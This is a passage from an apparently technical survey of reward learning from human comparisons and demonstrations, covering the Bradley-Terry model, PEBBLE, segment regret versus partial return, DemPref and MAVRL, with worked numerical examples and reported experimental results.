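where $p$ is the predicted probability of picking segment 1, the sum runs over all the answers, and $\mu = (\mu_1, \mu_2)$ records each one. It is $(1,0)$ if the labeller picks segment 1, $(0,1)$ if the labeller picks segment 2, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie. With totals of 5 and 4, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks the segment with 5, and 1.31 if the labeller picks the other one. Surprising answers also change the estimate more: the slope of the loss with respect to the difference in totals has a size of 0.27 after the expected answer and 0.73 after the unexpected one. A tie pulls the totals together.

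If labellers always pick A over B, the estimated difference in reward between them grows without bound, as in the corridor where all ten demonstrations went to the goal. Christiano and colleagues limit this growth by penalising large weights in the reward network. They adjust the penalty to keep the loss on held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on training answers.

People also make mistakes, even on easy comparisons. If the segments' total rewards differ by 10, the formula gives the worse segment a probability of about 0.00005 of being chosen, so a single mistaken answer adds about 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the labeller answers at random 10% of the time. The probability of any answer is then at least 5%, and no single answer can add more than about 3 to the loss.

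Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine whether a constant has been added to the reward of every step, because the constant changes both totals equally and leaves the predicted preferences the same. If all episodes have the same length, this doesn't matter, because the constant also changes every policy's return by the same amount. If reaching a goal ends the episode, the constant can determine whether the agent seeks or avoids the goal. An agent that loses 1 per step hurries to the goal, while one that gains 1 per step stays away from it for as long as it can. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, ran into this problem in their experiments and suspect it is one reason researchers so often force all episodes to the same length.

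### The training loop

The loop that Christiano and colleagues built in 2017 is still the template:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores the trajectories.
2. The program cuts many pairs of segments out of them and selects the most informative pairs.
3. A labeller picks the better segment of each pair, declares a tie, or skips the pair.
4. The program refits the reward network to all the answers so far.
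5. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the rewards that the network predicts, and the agent goes back to step 1.

In the 2017 system these processes ran in parallel, so the agent didn't wait for the labellers. These were contractors who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then judged clips lasting one to two seconds. Each judgment took three to five seconds, and a whole run took between half an hour and five hours of their time. They saw less than 1% of the agent's experience. The reward network predicted the reward for the rest, which makes the method affordable.

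For step 2, Christiano and colleagues train an ensemble, a group of reward networks that each learn from a different random resample of the answers. Every network predicts the answer for every candidate pair, and the program selects the pairs whose predictions vary most. Suppose three networks give segment 1 a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance of winning. An answer will favour some of these networks over others, so the pair is worth asking about. If all three give it a 50% chance, the program skips the pair, since the two segments may be equally good. Christiano and colleagues call the rule a crude approximation to asking the most useful question, and in some tasks it made the results worse.

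Step 5 is more complicated than ordinary reinforcement learning because the reward function changes while the agent is learning from it. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the agent's latest behaviour and then discard it. These algorithms cope well with a changing reward, but they need a lot of experience.

### What PEBBLE changed

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) describes a way to learn more from each comparison. An untrained agent moves at random, so a labeller's choice between two clips of its behaviour teaches it little. PEBBLE's agent therefore spends its first 10,000 steps exploring without labels. Its reward in this phase is the logarithm of the distance from its current state to a nearby state it has already visited, which leads it to seek out unfamiliar states. As a result, the first clips the labeller sees show a range of movements.

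PEBBLE also replaces the on-policy algorithm with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that stores all its experience in a replay buffer and learns from it many times. Each stored step includes the reward the network predicted at the time. These rewards become outdated when new answers change the network, so PEBBLE recomputes every reward in the buffer after each change. Otherwise, an agent might keep learning that lying on its back is good because an early version of the network gave it a high reward. Recomputing the rewards made a large difference on a four-legged walking task.

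The third change is that PEBBLE usually asks about the pairs whose predicted answer is closest to 50–50, including the pair that all three networks in the example above put at 50%. Both this rule and ensemble disagreement beat random selection on the four-legged task, but neither helped on the simpler walker and cheetah tasks.

With 1,400 answers from a synthetic labeller, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the benchmark reward in three locomotion tasks. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm, but even with up to 2,100 answers it performed worse than PPO trained on the benchmark reward. Each method was compared with its own underlying algorithm, so soft actor-critic's greater strength doesn't fully explain the difference. The agent also learned more from longer segments than from single steps, probably because longer segments give more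 context.

Lee and colleagues then answered the questions themselves. They taught a hopper to do a backflip with 50 answers. Christiano and colleagues had used about 900, although there is no score for comparing the two flips. Lee and colleagues also found that a walker trained on the benchmark reward reached the maximum score by walking on one leg. After 200 human answers, it walked on both legs. Because they had designed the system and knew what it needed, other people might have to give more answers.

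PEBBLE remains a standard baseline. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SENIOR* that selecting for uncertainty tends to produce questions that people can't answer well, such as a pair of clips in which a robot arm hardly moves. Their method selects clips with plenty of movement in clearly different directions. It also gives the agent a bonus for visiting rarely seen states that resemble those in the preferred clips. On six Meta-World tasks, adding both parts to PEBBLE raised the average success rate from 53% to 86%.

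A program answered the questions in these simulated tests, and it judges a motionless arm as easily as a moving one. The gain must therefore come from more informative clips or better exploration, and the tests can't show whether people would make fewer mistakes. That question matters because Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, found that people's answers became less useful than a program's late in training.

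### Partial return and segment regret

The Bradley-Terry formula turns a score for each segment into a probability, but it doesn't specify what the score should be. Christiano, Lee, Ni and their colleagues all use the segment's partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within it. This assumes that people judge segments by their partial return, which Knox and colleagues think is wrong.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 for every step and stands five steps from a goal that ends the episode. One clip shows it taking three steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking three steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −3, so the model predicts that labellers will split evenly between them. Most people would surely pick the clip in which the agent approaches the goal.

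Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge segment regret, which measures how much worse a segment is than optimal behaviour from the same starting state. If nothing happens by chance, it is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big( \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) \Big),$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a state under the best policy. Five steps from the goal, $V^*$ is −5. The approaching agent spends 3 and has two steps left, so its regret is $-5 - (-3 - 2) = 0$. The retreating agent spends 3 and has eight steps left, so its regret is $-5 - (-3 - 8) = 6$. Each step in the wrong direction costs 2, one for the step and one for undoing it. Putting minus the regret into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the total reward gives a 99.8% chance that the labeller picks the approaching agent.

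The two models can also favour opposite clips. Knox and colleagues describe a clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall. In another clip, a car on course for a crash escapes with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape reduces the reward in the second and the crash happens after the first ends. But the first clip also has the higher regret, because it starts in a safe state and ends in a terrible one, so the regret model favours the second.

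The models agree when two segments start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance. The starting values then cancel and the final values are zero, which leaves only the partial returns. The models therefore disagree about clips cut from the middle of a trajectory, which are what the standard loop shows to its labellers.

When chance plays a part, the formula above would penalise a good decision for bad luck. The general definition of segment regret avoids this by comparing each action's expected return with that of the best action:

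$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \big].$$

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action that gives 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize drops to 9, the gamble is worth −0.5, and the agent should decline. A labeller who always picks the clip with the higher partial return prefers winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, with either prize. Because the answers are the same in both cases, no number of them would show whether the agent should gamble. A labeller who judges by regret picks both gambling clips over the safe one when the prize is 11, including the one that ends in a loss, and picks the safe clip when the prize is 9.

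The labeller's mistakes would in principle help the partial-return learner, because their frequency depends on the size of the reward, but here they would be far too rare. With a rationality coefficient of 1, the labeller would choose playing safe over winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were 11, and about once in 8,000 if it were 9.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret always determine which policies are optimal. Optimal segments have zero regret and every other segment has more, so the answers show which segments are optimal. Those segments contain all the optimal actions in each state. The proof concerns optimal policies in the environment the segments come from, and doesn't guarantee that the learner recovers the reward function itself.

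### How people answered in the delivery task

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, to judge clips of a delivery van in a 10×10 gridworld. The van receives a reward of 50 for reaching its destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. Each step subtracts 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A square with a coin adds 1, and one with a roadblock subtracts 1.

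The researchers taught people these rules in terms of dollars and let them drive the van on practice maps. Each person then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

Knox and colleagues gave each model the true reward function, fitted only its overall scale, and measured the cross-entropy loss on held-out answers. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. The partial-return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57% for the answers participants actually gave. The regret model describes the answers better, but the difference is small and both models leave most of the variation unexplained.

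A second analysis supports the same conclusion without relying on the Bradley-Terry formula. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to pick the segment that improved the van's position more (a rank correlation of at least 0.3), which partial return alone can't explain.

The regret model assumes that a labeller can recognise optimal behaviour, which Knox and colleagues accept is less true of people with little expertise. Their participants knew the rules and had practised, which should help them notice regret. The researchers tried to make the test fair by designing a task in which bad moves are obvious but the best move is often hard to work out.

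They also hid the reward function and tried to recover it from the answers. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, meaning ones that closed more than 90% of the gap between random and optimal behaviour. With about 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often than the other.

The partial-return model reached that level only with a second batch of pairs, which Knox and colleagues had collected purely to improve its results. Without this batch, it did worse than a policy that moves at random. In the added pairs, one clip reaches the end of an episode early and the other doesn't. The two clips therefore contain different numbers of rewarded steps, so a constant added to every step's reward no longer cancels out.

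### An advantage mistaken for a reward

If partial return describes people poorly, it is odd that agents trained with it do so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation. Suppose people answer by regret while the programmer assumes partial return. The program searches for a function whose sum over each segment explains the answers. The function that fits is not the reward but the optimal advantage,

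$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for every other action. Its sum over a segment is exactly minus the segment regret. In the walk to the goal, the true reward is −1 in both directions, but the learned function gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. The programmer takes these numbers for rewards and trains an agent on them.

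Training with $A^*$ as the reward still works. An agent that always takes the best action collects 0, and no policy can collect more, so the same policies are optimal for $A^*$ and for the true reward. The discount factor stops mattering because the best possible future is worth 0 from every state. Learning also gets easier because the reward after each step already shows whether the action was right. $A^*$ is the true reward plus potential-based shaping with $V^*$ as the potential, the same kind of addition that AIRL's second network is meant to absorb.

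Knox and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning step is then unnecessary. In each state, the agent could take the action with the highest value under the learned function. That is also safer when the function contains errors. Suppose the program has added 1.5 to every value in the walk example, which comparisons between equally long segments can't rule out. A step towards the goal now gives 1.5 and a step away gives −0.5. An agent that takes the action with the higher value still walks to the goal. An agent that maximises its total reward without discounting paces back and forth instead, because each round trip adds 1 to its total and it would receive no more reward after reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues attribute the damage from such errors to loops of this kind.

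The learned function is also hard to reuse because an advantage depends on the map as well as the goal. AIRL's function before the split has the same problem. If someone builds a wall across the agent's path, a step into the wall still gives 0 and a detour gives negative values, so the agent pushes against the wall indefinitely. With the true reward of −1 per step, it would go around the wall.

### Changing how people answer

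Researchers can also try to close the gap by getting people to answer in the way the learner assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with variants of the delivery task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026). (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common name for training on comparisons.) Their stated aim was to change how people turn their goals into answers, not the goals themselves. All participants learned the same reward function, and each experiment had a control group that was not steered towards either model.

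In one experiment, people saw each clip's partial return or its regret but were not told to use the number. This can't work outside the laboratory, because computing the numbers requires the reward function one is trying to learn, but it tests whether people's comparisons can be influenced at all. Another experiment taught people to calculate one of the quantities and let them practise with feedback. A follow-up gave the same lessons with the delivery van and then asked people about a spaceship in a new gridworld with different rewards.

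The lightest intervention changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Other groups saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage preferences based on partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage preferences based on regret.

A last experiment repeated the rewording in a map with tunnels that send the van to a random place. This randomness makes regret differ from the change in expected return, which counts the reward within the clip and any improvement in position, even if it came from luck. To target the change in expected return, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

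| Intervention | Target | People (intervention / control) | Shift in answers towards the target | Learned reward compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Number on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
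| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | None | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Small, not significant | Better |
| New question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Small, not significant | Better |
| New question, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Small, not significant | Mixed |

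The numbers on screen and the training clearly changed how people answered, while rewording the question had small effects. One rewording, which asked people which path they would prefer to start with, moved answers significantly towards regret, although regret was not its target.

The statistical tests in the training and question experiments overstate the significance of the results, because they compare 450 to 500 answers per group that come from only nine or ten people, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The conclusions about the learned rewards are weaker still, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reached them by inspecting how often each group's data led to near-optimal policies. In one case the learned reward improved although the answers had not measurably shifted towards the target model, so something other than a closer fit may have helped.

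Training people to use partial return made their answers fit that model much better, but the reward functions learned from those answers were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return itself, which can leave the reward function undetermined even if people follow the model faithfully.

They suspect that the regret training didn't carry over to the spaceship game because calculating regret and then learning a new game tired participants. Those taught regret reported more trouble concentrating than those taught partial return. There was also less room for improvement, since even the untrained control group's answers fitted regret better than the trained group's answers fitted partial return.

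### Whether to keep partial return

The strongest reason to keep partial return is that it is easy to use. The learner adds up the network's outputs over each clip and adjusts the network to fit the comparisons. Computing regret requires the optimal values for the current reward estimate, and these change with every adjustment, so an exact method would have to solve the whole task again each time.

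In 2022, Knox and colleagues found an approximation that takes less computation. Before learning starts, they take a set of policies and calculate how much of each feature, such as brick road or coins, each policy would collect starting from each square. The value of each policy under any candidate reward is then a weighted sum, and they use the best policy in the set in place of the optimal one. The quality of the approximation depends on the set of policies. The method works for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, but a camera image of a robot arm doesn't come with a list of features.

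Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, several of whom helped to develop the regret model, still call partial return appealing because it is simple and much research builds on it. It is also easier to explain to a labeller than regret. In the delivery task, it led to near-optimal policies when given enough answers, including some about clips that end early.

Advocates of regret can reply that, if Knox and colleagues are right about the advantage function, partial-return learners do well partly because people answer by regret, and the programmer has mislabelled the learned advantage function as a reward function. Regret-based learning can also avoid computing optimal values. Contrastive preference learning, a 2023 method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite, does this by learning a policy directly from the answers, but it doesn't produce a reward function that could be used on a new map.

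Neither side has tested its case on real people in the tasks where the choice matters most. The human evidence for regret comes from small gridworlds with known rules, where a computer can calculate the regret of every clip. In the 17-dimensional cheetah task, nobody knows the optimal values, and a labeller watching a one-second clip may have only a vague idea of the best next movement.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking labellers to judge both outcomes and decisions, since the answers contain different information. For example, a labeller can prefer winning the lottery to losing it and still judge that buying the ticket was a mistake.

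## Combining demonstrations and comparisons

Demonstrations and comparisons have different strengths, so a learner can benefit from using both, but it needs a rule for weighting them.

### Feedback as a choice between options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed such a rule in 2020 and called it reward-rational choice. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, restate it as follows. A person who gives feedback picks an option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$, and a grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into a trajectory. The person is Boltzmann-rational about the total reward $R$ of these trajectories:

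$$P(c \mid R) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, R(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, R(\psi(c')))}.$$

In a comparison, the set contains two clips and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. The set for a demonstration contains everything the person could have done. Many learners apply the formula one step at a time, replacing the total reward with the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action, which gives the Boltzmann-rational policy used earlier. An emergency stop also gives a robot's supervisor two options. Pressing the button chooses a trajectory in which the robot stays where it is, and not pressing it chooses the one the robot was following, so letting the robot continue is also feedback.

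Ratings fit the formula less well. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) maps every rating of a clip to the clip itself, so the formula alone would make one star as likely as five. The learner needs another rule to interpret the numbers.

If the pieces of feedback are independent of each other once the reward is given, their likelihoods multiply:

$$p(R \mid \text{all feedback}) \propto p(R) \prod_{\text{demonstrations}} P(\xi \mid R, \beta_D) \prod_{\text{comparisons}} P(c \mid R, \beta_C).$$

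Larian and colleagues studied how far each kind of feedback narrows the range of possible rewards when the person never makes a mistake. In a small gridworld with two features, five demonstrations narrowed the range more than five comparisons, because each demonstration shows that one route is at least as good as all its alternatives. But they prove that with unlimited feedback, comparisons always narrow the range more than demonstrations do. A perfect demonstrator avoids both lava and dead ends and so never reveals which is worse, but a person can be asked to compare the two directly.

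### A first estimate and its refinement

In the corridor, where a waypoint gives 1 and a more distant goal gives an unknown reward $\theta$, the probability of $\theta = 3$ after ten demonstrations was 44%, with about a quarter each on 2 and 4. Suppose the same person then compares two clips, one that reaches the goal once and one that reaches waypoints three times, for a total of 3. With $\beta = 1$, the person picks the goal clip 27% of the time if $\theta = 2$, 50% if it is 3, and 73% if it is 4. If ten such comparisons split evenly, the probability of $\theta = 3$ rises to 73%.

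The demonstrations also help the learner choose which comparison to ask for. If the second clip had contained ten waypoints, every candidate from 1 to 4 would have predicted the same answer more than 99% of the time, and the learner would have gained almost no information from asking.

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, built a system called DemPref on this idea. It assumes that a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of known features, $w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, where the weight vector $w$ has length 1 at most. The demonstrations give the first estimate,

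$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(\beta_D \sum_{\text{demonstrations}} w \cdot \Phi(\xi)\Big),$$

and each answer to a comparison then updates it by Bayes' rule.

This formula simplifies the full likelihood, which would divide by a sum over all the trajectories the person could have produced. That sum depends on $w$ and is hard to compute. Without it, the estimate favours any weights that give the demonstration a high reward, even if they give every other trajectory the same high reward.

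### Lunar Lander, driving and a robot arm

Palan and colleagues tested DemPref in three simulated tasks: Lunar Lander, driving on a highway among other cars, and reaching for a goal with a Fetch robot's arm while keeping it low. Each task had three or four features, such as the car's speed and its distance from the centre of the lane. A program answered the comparisons and produced the demonstrations by searching for controls that earn a high true reward. The score was the cosine similarity between the learned and true weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

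One demonstration and ten comparisons brought the learner as close to the true weights as comparisons alone did after 30 in driving, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 on the Fetch arm. The paper describes runs of 25 comparisons, so it isn't clear how the figures of 30 and 35 arose. Three demonstrations helped more than one in Lunar Lander, but in driving they did so only early on. On the Fetch arm, three did worse than one but better than none.

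Palan and colleagues blame the quality of the Fetch demonstrations, since good reaching movements are harder to produce. The shortcut in their formula may have made this worse, because three similar demonstrations count three times as much as one, even if the second and third add nothing new.

The researchers then asked 15 people to train a real Fetch robot in two ways. In one, people gave five demonstrations with a keyboard, and the learner used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. In the other, DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparison questions. The researchers trained a policy on each learned reward in simulation and ran it on the robot with the objects in new positions. People judged that the robot trained with DemPref did the task better, and they said they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both). They didn't find DemPref easier, partly because each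 question took about 45 seconds to generate.

Many participants struggled to steer the arm. The robots trained on demonstrations alone often didn't try to reach the goal, because the learner had put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle, and in one test layout the obstacle was closer than before. The study shows that comparisons improved on this kind of demonstration, but it had no group that gave only comparisons, so the evidence that demonstrations helped comes from the simulations.

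### Choosing questions people can answer

DemPref at first picked the comparisons whose answers it could predict least. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, prove that two identical clips are an optimal question by this criterion, although the answer reveals nothing. (Their paper also reports the simulations and the Fetch study above, so it doesn't replicate them.) They replaced the criterion with information gain:

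$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer} \mid \text{current belief}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big].$$

$H$ is entropy, which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for an answer that is certain. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's weights. For two identical clips, both terms are 1 and the gain is 0. In the earlier example of three networks that give a segment a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance of winning, the gain is $1 - 0.65 = 0.35$ bits. If all three give it 50%, the gain is 0, although PEBBLE's usual rule would rate this pair and the previous one equally.

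In studies with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on the real Fetch robot, participants found the information-gain questions easier. In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the learner produced from their answers.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that demonstrations should come before comparisons. A demonstration contains the same information either way, but a learner that already has it can choose better questions. This is clearly right for a single question. The argument is weaker for several questions, because picking the best next question each time doesn't guarantee the best sequence. In their simulations, putting the demonstration first was consistently better, but only slightly. Leaving it out did much more harm than putting it later, especially in the first few questions.

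### Demonstrations as a guide to exploration

In Atari games, a learner that sees only the screen has no short list of features to weigh. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used demonstrations mainly to show the agent where to go. They first trained the policy to imitate an expert game tester, then ran the usual comparison loop with up to 6,800 answers, mostly from a synthetic labeller. In one variant, the program also generated comparisons automatically, marking clips from the demonstrations as better than clips of the early agent.

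Combining demonstrations with only about 1,000 comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent has to explore for a long time before it scores, comparisons alone led to no progress. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single game, already helped a lot, much as a few demonstrations did in DemPref.

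Bad demonstrations did harm here too. The expert played Enduro, a racing game, rather poorly, and agents did better without the demonstrations. In Breakout, the expert never tunnelled behind the wall of bricks, so the automatic answers trained the reward network to assign higher reward to a worse style of play.

Ibarz and colleagues also froze the reward networks from successful runs and used them, without further updates, to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, and they did far worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the network overrated. In normal training, such behaviour soon appears in the clips, the labeller marks it down, and the next update corrects the network. Ibarz and colleagues saw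 lasting exploitation only when the updates had stopped, though scores sometimes dipped temporarily during normal training.

### The exchange rate between kinds of feedback

When likelihoods are multiplied, the rationality coefficients determine how much each kind of feedback counts. If two options are nearly equal in value, the information that a choice carries about the difference is proportional to $\beta^2$. A learner that assumes $\beta = 2$ for comparisons and 1 for demonstrations therefore gives one comparison about as much weight as four demonstrated choices between options that differ by the same amount.

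Bıyık and colleagues normally set the coefficient to 0.02 for demonstrations and, in effect, to 1 for comparisons. If a demonstration earns 50 more reward under one set of weights than under another, it multiplies the odds in favour of the first set by $e^{0.02 \times 50} \approx 2.7$. When they tested the order of feedback with a flawless demonstration, they raised the demonstration coefficient to 0.2, so the same difference would multiply the odds by about 22,000.

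A wrong coefficient changes both the estimate and the learner's confidence in it. In the corridor, eight of ten demonstrations go to the goal, which gives $\theta \approx 2.95$ if the learner correctly assumes $\beta = 1$. If it assumes 5, the estimate drops by almost half:

$$5\,(0.81\,\theta - 1) = \ln 4, \qquad \theta \approx 1.58.$$

Among the candidates 1, 2, 3 and 4, it now puts more than 98% on 2 and about 0.05% on 3. The ten evenly split comparisons from before favor 3, but they no longer make any visible difference. It would take about 64 of them to make 3 as probable as 2.

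Underestimating $\beta$ also shifts the estimate, but it leaves the probability spread across the four candidates. With an assumed $\beta$ of 0.2, their probabilities range from 12% to 40%, so further evidence can still correct the mistake.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) fitted a separate rationality coefficient to data for each kind of feedback, instead of assuming one default value. They tested this in simulations and in a study with real people. They found that overestimating people's rationality can make both the inferred reward and the behaviour trained on it much worse. Fitting the coefficient helped even when people made systematic mistakes that the Boltzmann model doesn't describe.

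They also found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people act very poorly, even if the coefficient is the same for both. For example, suppose that at each of ten steps a person chooses between a square worth 1 and a square worth 0, with $\beta = 0.1$. The person picks the better square about 52% of the time, so the majority of the ten choices identifies it with a probability of only 56% (with a coin toss for ties). If the person instead compares a clip of ten squares worth 1 with a clip of ten squares worth 0, the totals differ by 10, and the person picks the better clip 73% of the time.

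With $\beta = 1$, the person would almost always pick the right clip whether each good square were worth 1 or 2. We can tell these values apart from the demonstration, because the person would step on a good square 73% of the time if it were worth 1 and 88% of the time if it were worth 2.

Larger rewards and a larger $\beta$ have the same effect on behaviour, so fitting a coefficient requires extra information, either from a practice task with a known reward or from the other kind of feedback. In the corridor, for example, evenly split comparisons give $\theta = 3$ whatever their own coefficient is, and eight demonstrations out of ten then imply a $\beta$ of about 0.97 for demonstrations.

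### Equal budgets and wrong noise settings

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. Its method learns from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals at once. One neural network outputs a mean and a spread for the reward of each state and action, and another estimates the values of actions. Training combines all the feedback by adding up the log-likelihoods. The method extends AVRIL, the fast method that was overconfident in Bajgar and colleagues' test, so its uncertainty estimates may also be overconfident.

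MAVRL's learned rewards in one gridworld show that a demonstration doesn't always give a broad first estimate. The estimates had low uncertainty along the demonstrated route and high uncertainty for most other squares, while comparisons covered more of the map. One trajectory provides information about every weight in DemPref because there are so few of them, but this doesn't carry over to a network that can give each square its own reward.

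In the main experiment, the combination of all four kinds of feedback scored 95 to 100 in three gridworlds, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. But this combination used 385 pieces of feedback, while comparisons alone used 64. Baur and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the same total for every combination, using 256 pieces in Lunar Lander and 64 elsewhere. In the table below, Acrobot is a two-part pendulum that the agent has to swing up, and CartPole is a cart that balances a pole.

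| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Both | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.0 | 45.4 | 67.5 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 70.0 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 74.5 | 45.0 | 55.9 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 98.3 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 94.0 | 112.4 |

Demonstrations and comparisons together did not clearly beat the better of the two alone in any of the six tasks. Their lead in the cliff grid was within the margin of error of about ten points. Demonstrations with ratings were the strongest pair in two of the grids, at 99.1 and 88.2. Much of the full combination's advantage in the gridworlds therefore came from having more feedback.

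Equal budgets are also hard to define. Baur and colleagues count a demonstration and a comparison as one piece each, although landing a craft takes more effort than choosing between two clips. They also used a search program to choose how to split each budget by checking the true return, which nobody can do when the reward is unknown.

They also gave the learner wrong noise settings, using the larger amounts of feedback from the main experiment. For comparisons, the simulated labeller answered almost at random, with $\beta = 0.01$, while the learner assumed 5. With all four kinds of feedback, the score fell only from 100 to 90 in both the cliff grid and the sparse grid. For demonstrations, the true coefficient was 0.1 and the learner assumed 10. The score then fell to 38 in the cliff grid and 50 in the sparse grid, about as low as when all four settings were wrong.

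Each of these runs contained one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals. When the learner treated a poor demonstration as more reliable than it was, that demonstration outweighed most of the other feedback. The size of the error in $\beta$ doesn't explain this, since $\beta$ was wrong by a factor of 500 for comparisons and 100 for demonstrations. The two $\beta$ values aren't on the same scale anyway, because $\beta$ multiplies the average reward per step of a clip for comparisons and the long-run value of an action for demonstrations.

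All the feedback in these tests came from programs with the same reward function and independent random errors. With people, neither condition is guaranteed.

### Whether the evidence is independent

Bıyık and colleagues state the assumption openly: people don't consider their earlier demonstrations when giving a new one, and their answers depend only on the question and their reward function. (That the learner picks its questions in the light of the demonstrations is harmless, because it knows which questions it asked.)

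However, people can repeat a choice out of habit. Suppose someone in the corridor chooses a destination ten times and repeats each trip ten times without reconsidering. The learner sees 100 demonstrations, 80 of them to the goal, and assigns 99% probability to $\theta = 3$. But the person made only ten decisions, which justify a probability of 44%. Clumsy keyboard controls can have a similar effect by pushing all five demonstrations of a robot arm off course in the same direction.

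Demonstrations and comparisons may also reflect different rewards. Palan and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Basu and others, which found that people want an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they do. In the Atari experiments with human labels, the demonstrator and the labellers were different people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labellers penalised the character's death, although the game score does not.

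Fitting the rationality coefficient $\beta$ can hide such a conflict. If someone always drives at 120 km/h but prefers clips of a car going 100, a learner that gives more weight to the comparisons will treat the driving as erratic and fit a low $\beta$ to the demonstrations. But random errors would fall on both sides of 100, and this driver is always above it. A learner could check for one-sided errors before multiplying the likelihoods.

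## Simulated and human demonstrators

Most demonstrations in the experiments so far came from programs. Programs cost little to run and can produce as many demonstrations as needed, and researchers can give them any reward function. But few of these programs have a consistent habit like that of the driver who always drives above 100.

### Programs that stand in for people

Researchers mainly use four kinds of program to simulate demonstrators. One is a soft-optimal planner, which computes the optimal values from the benchmark reward and then chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula. Baur and colleagues generate their demonstrations this way. The planner errs at random, but it makes errors that lose a lot of reward less often than errors that lose little.

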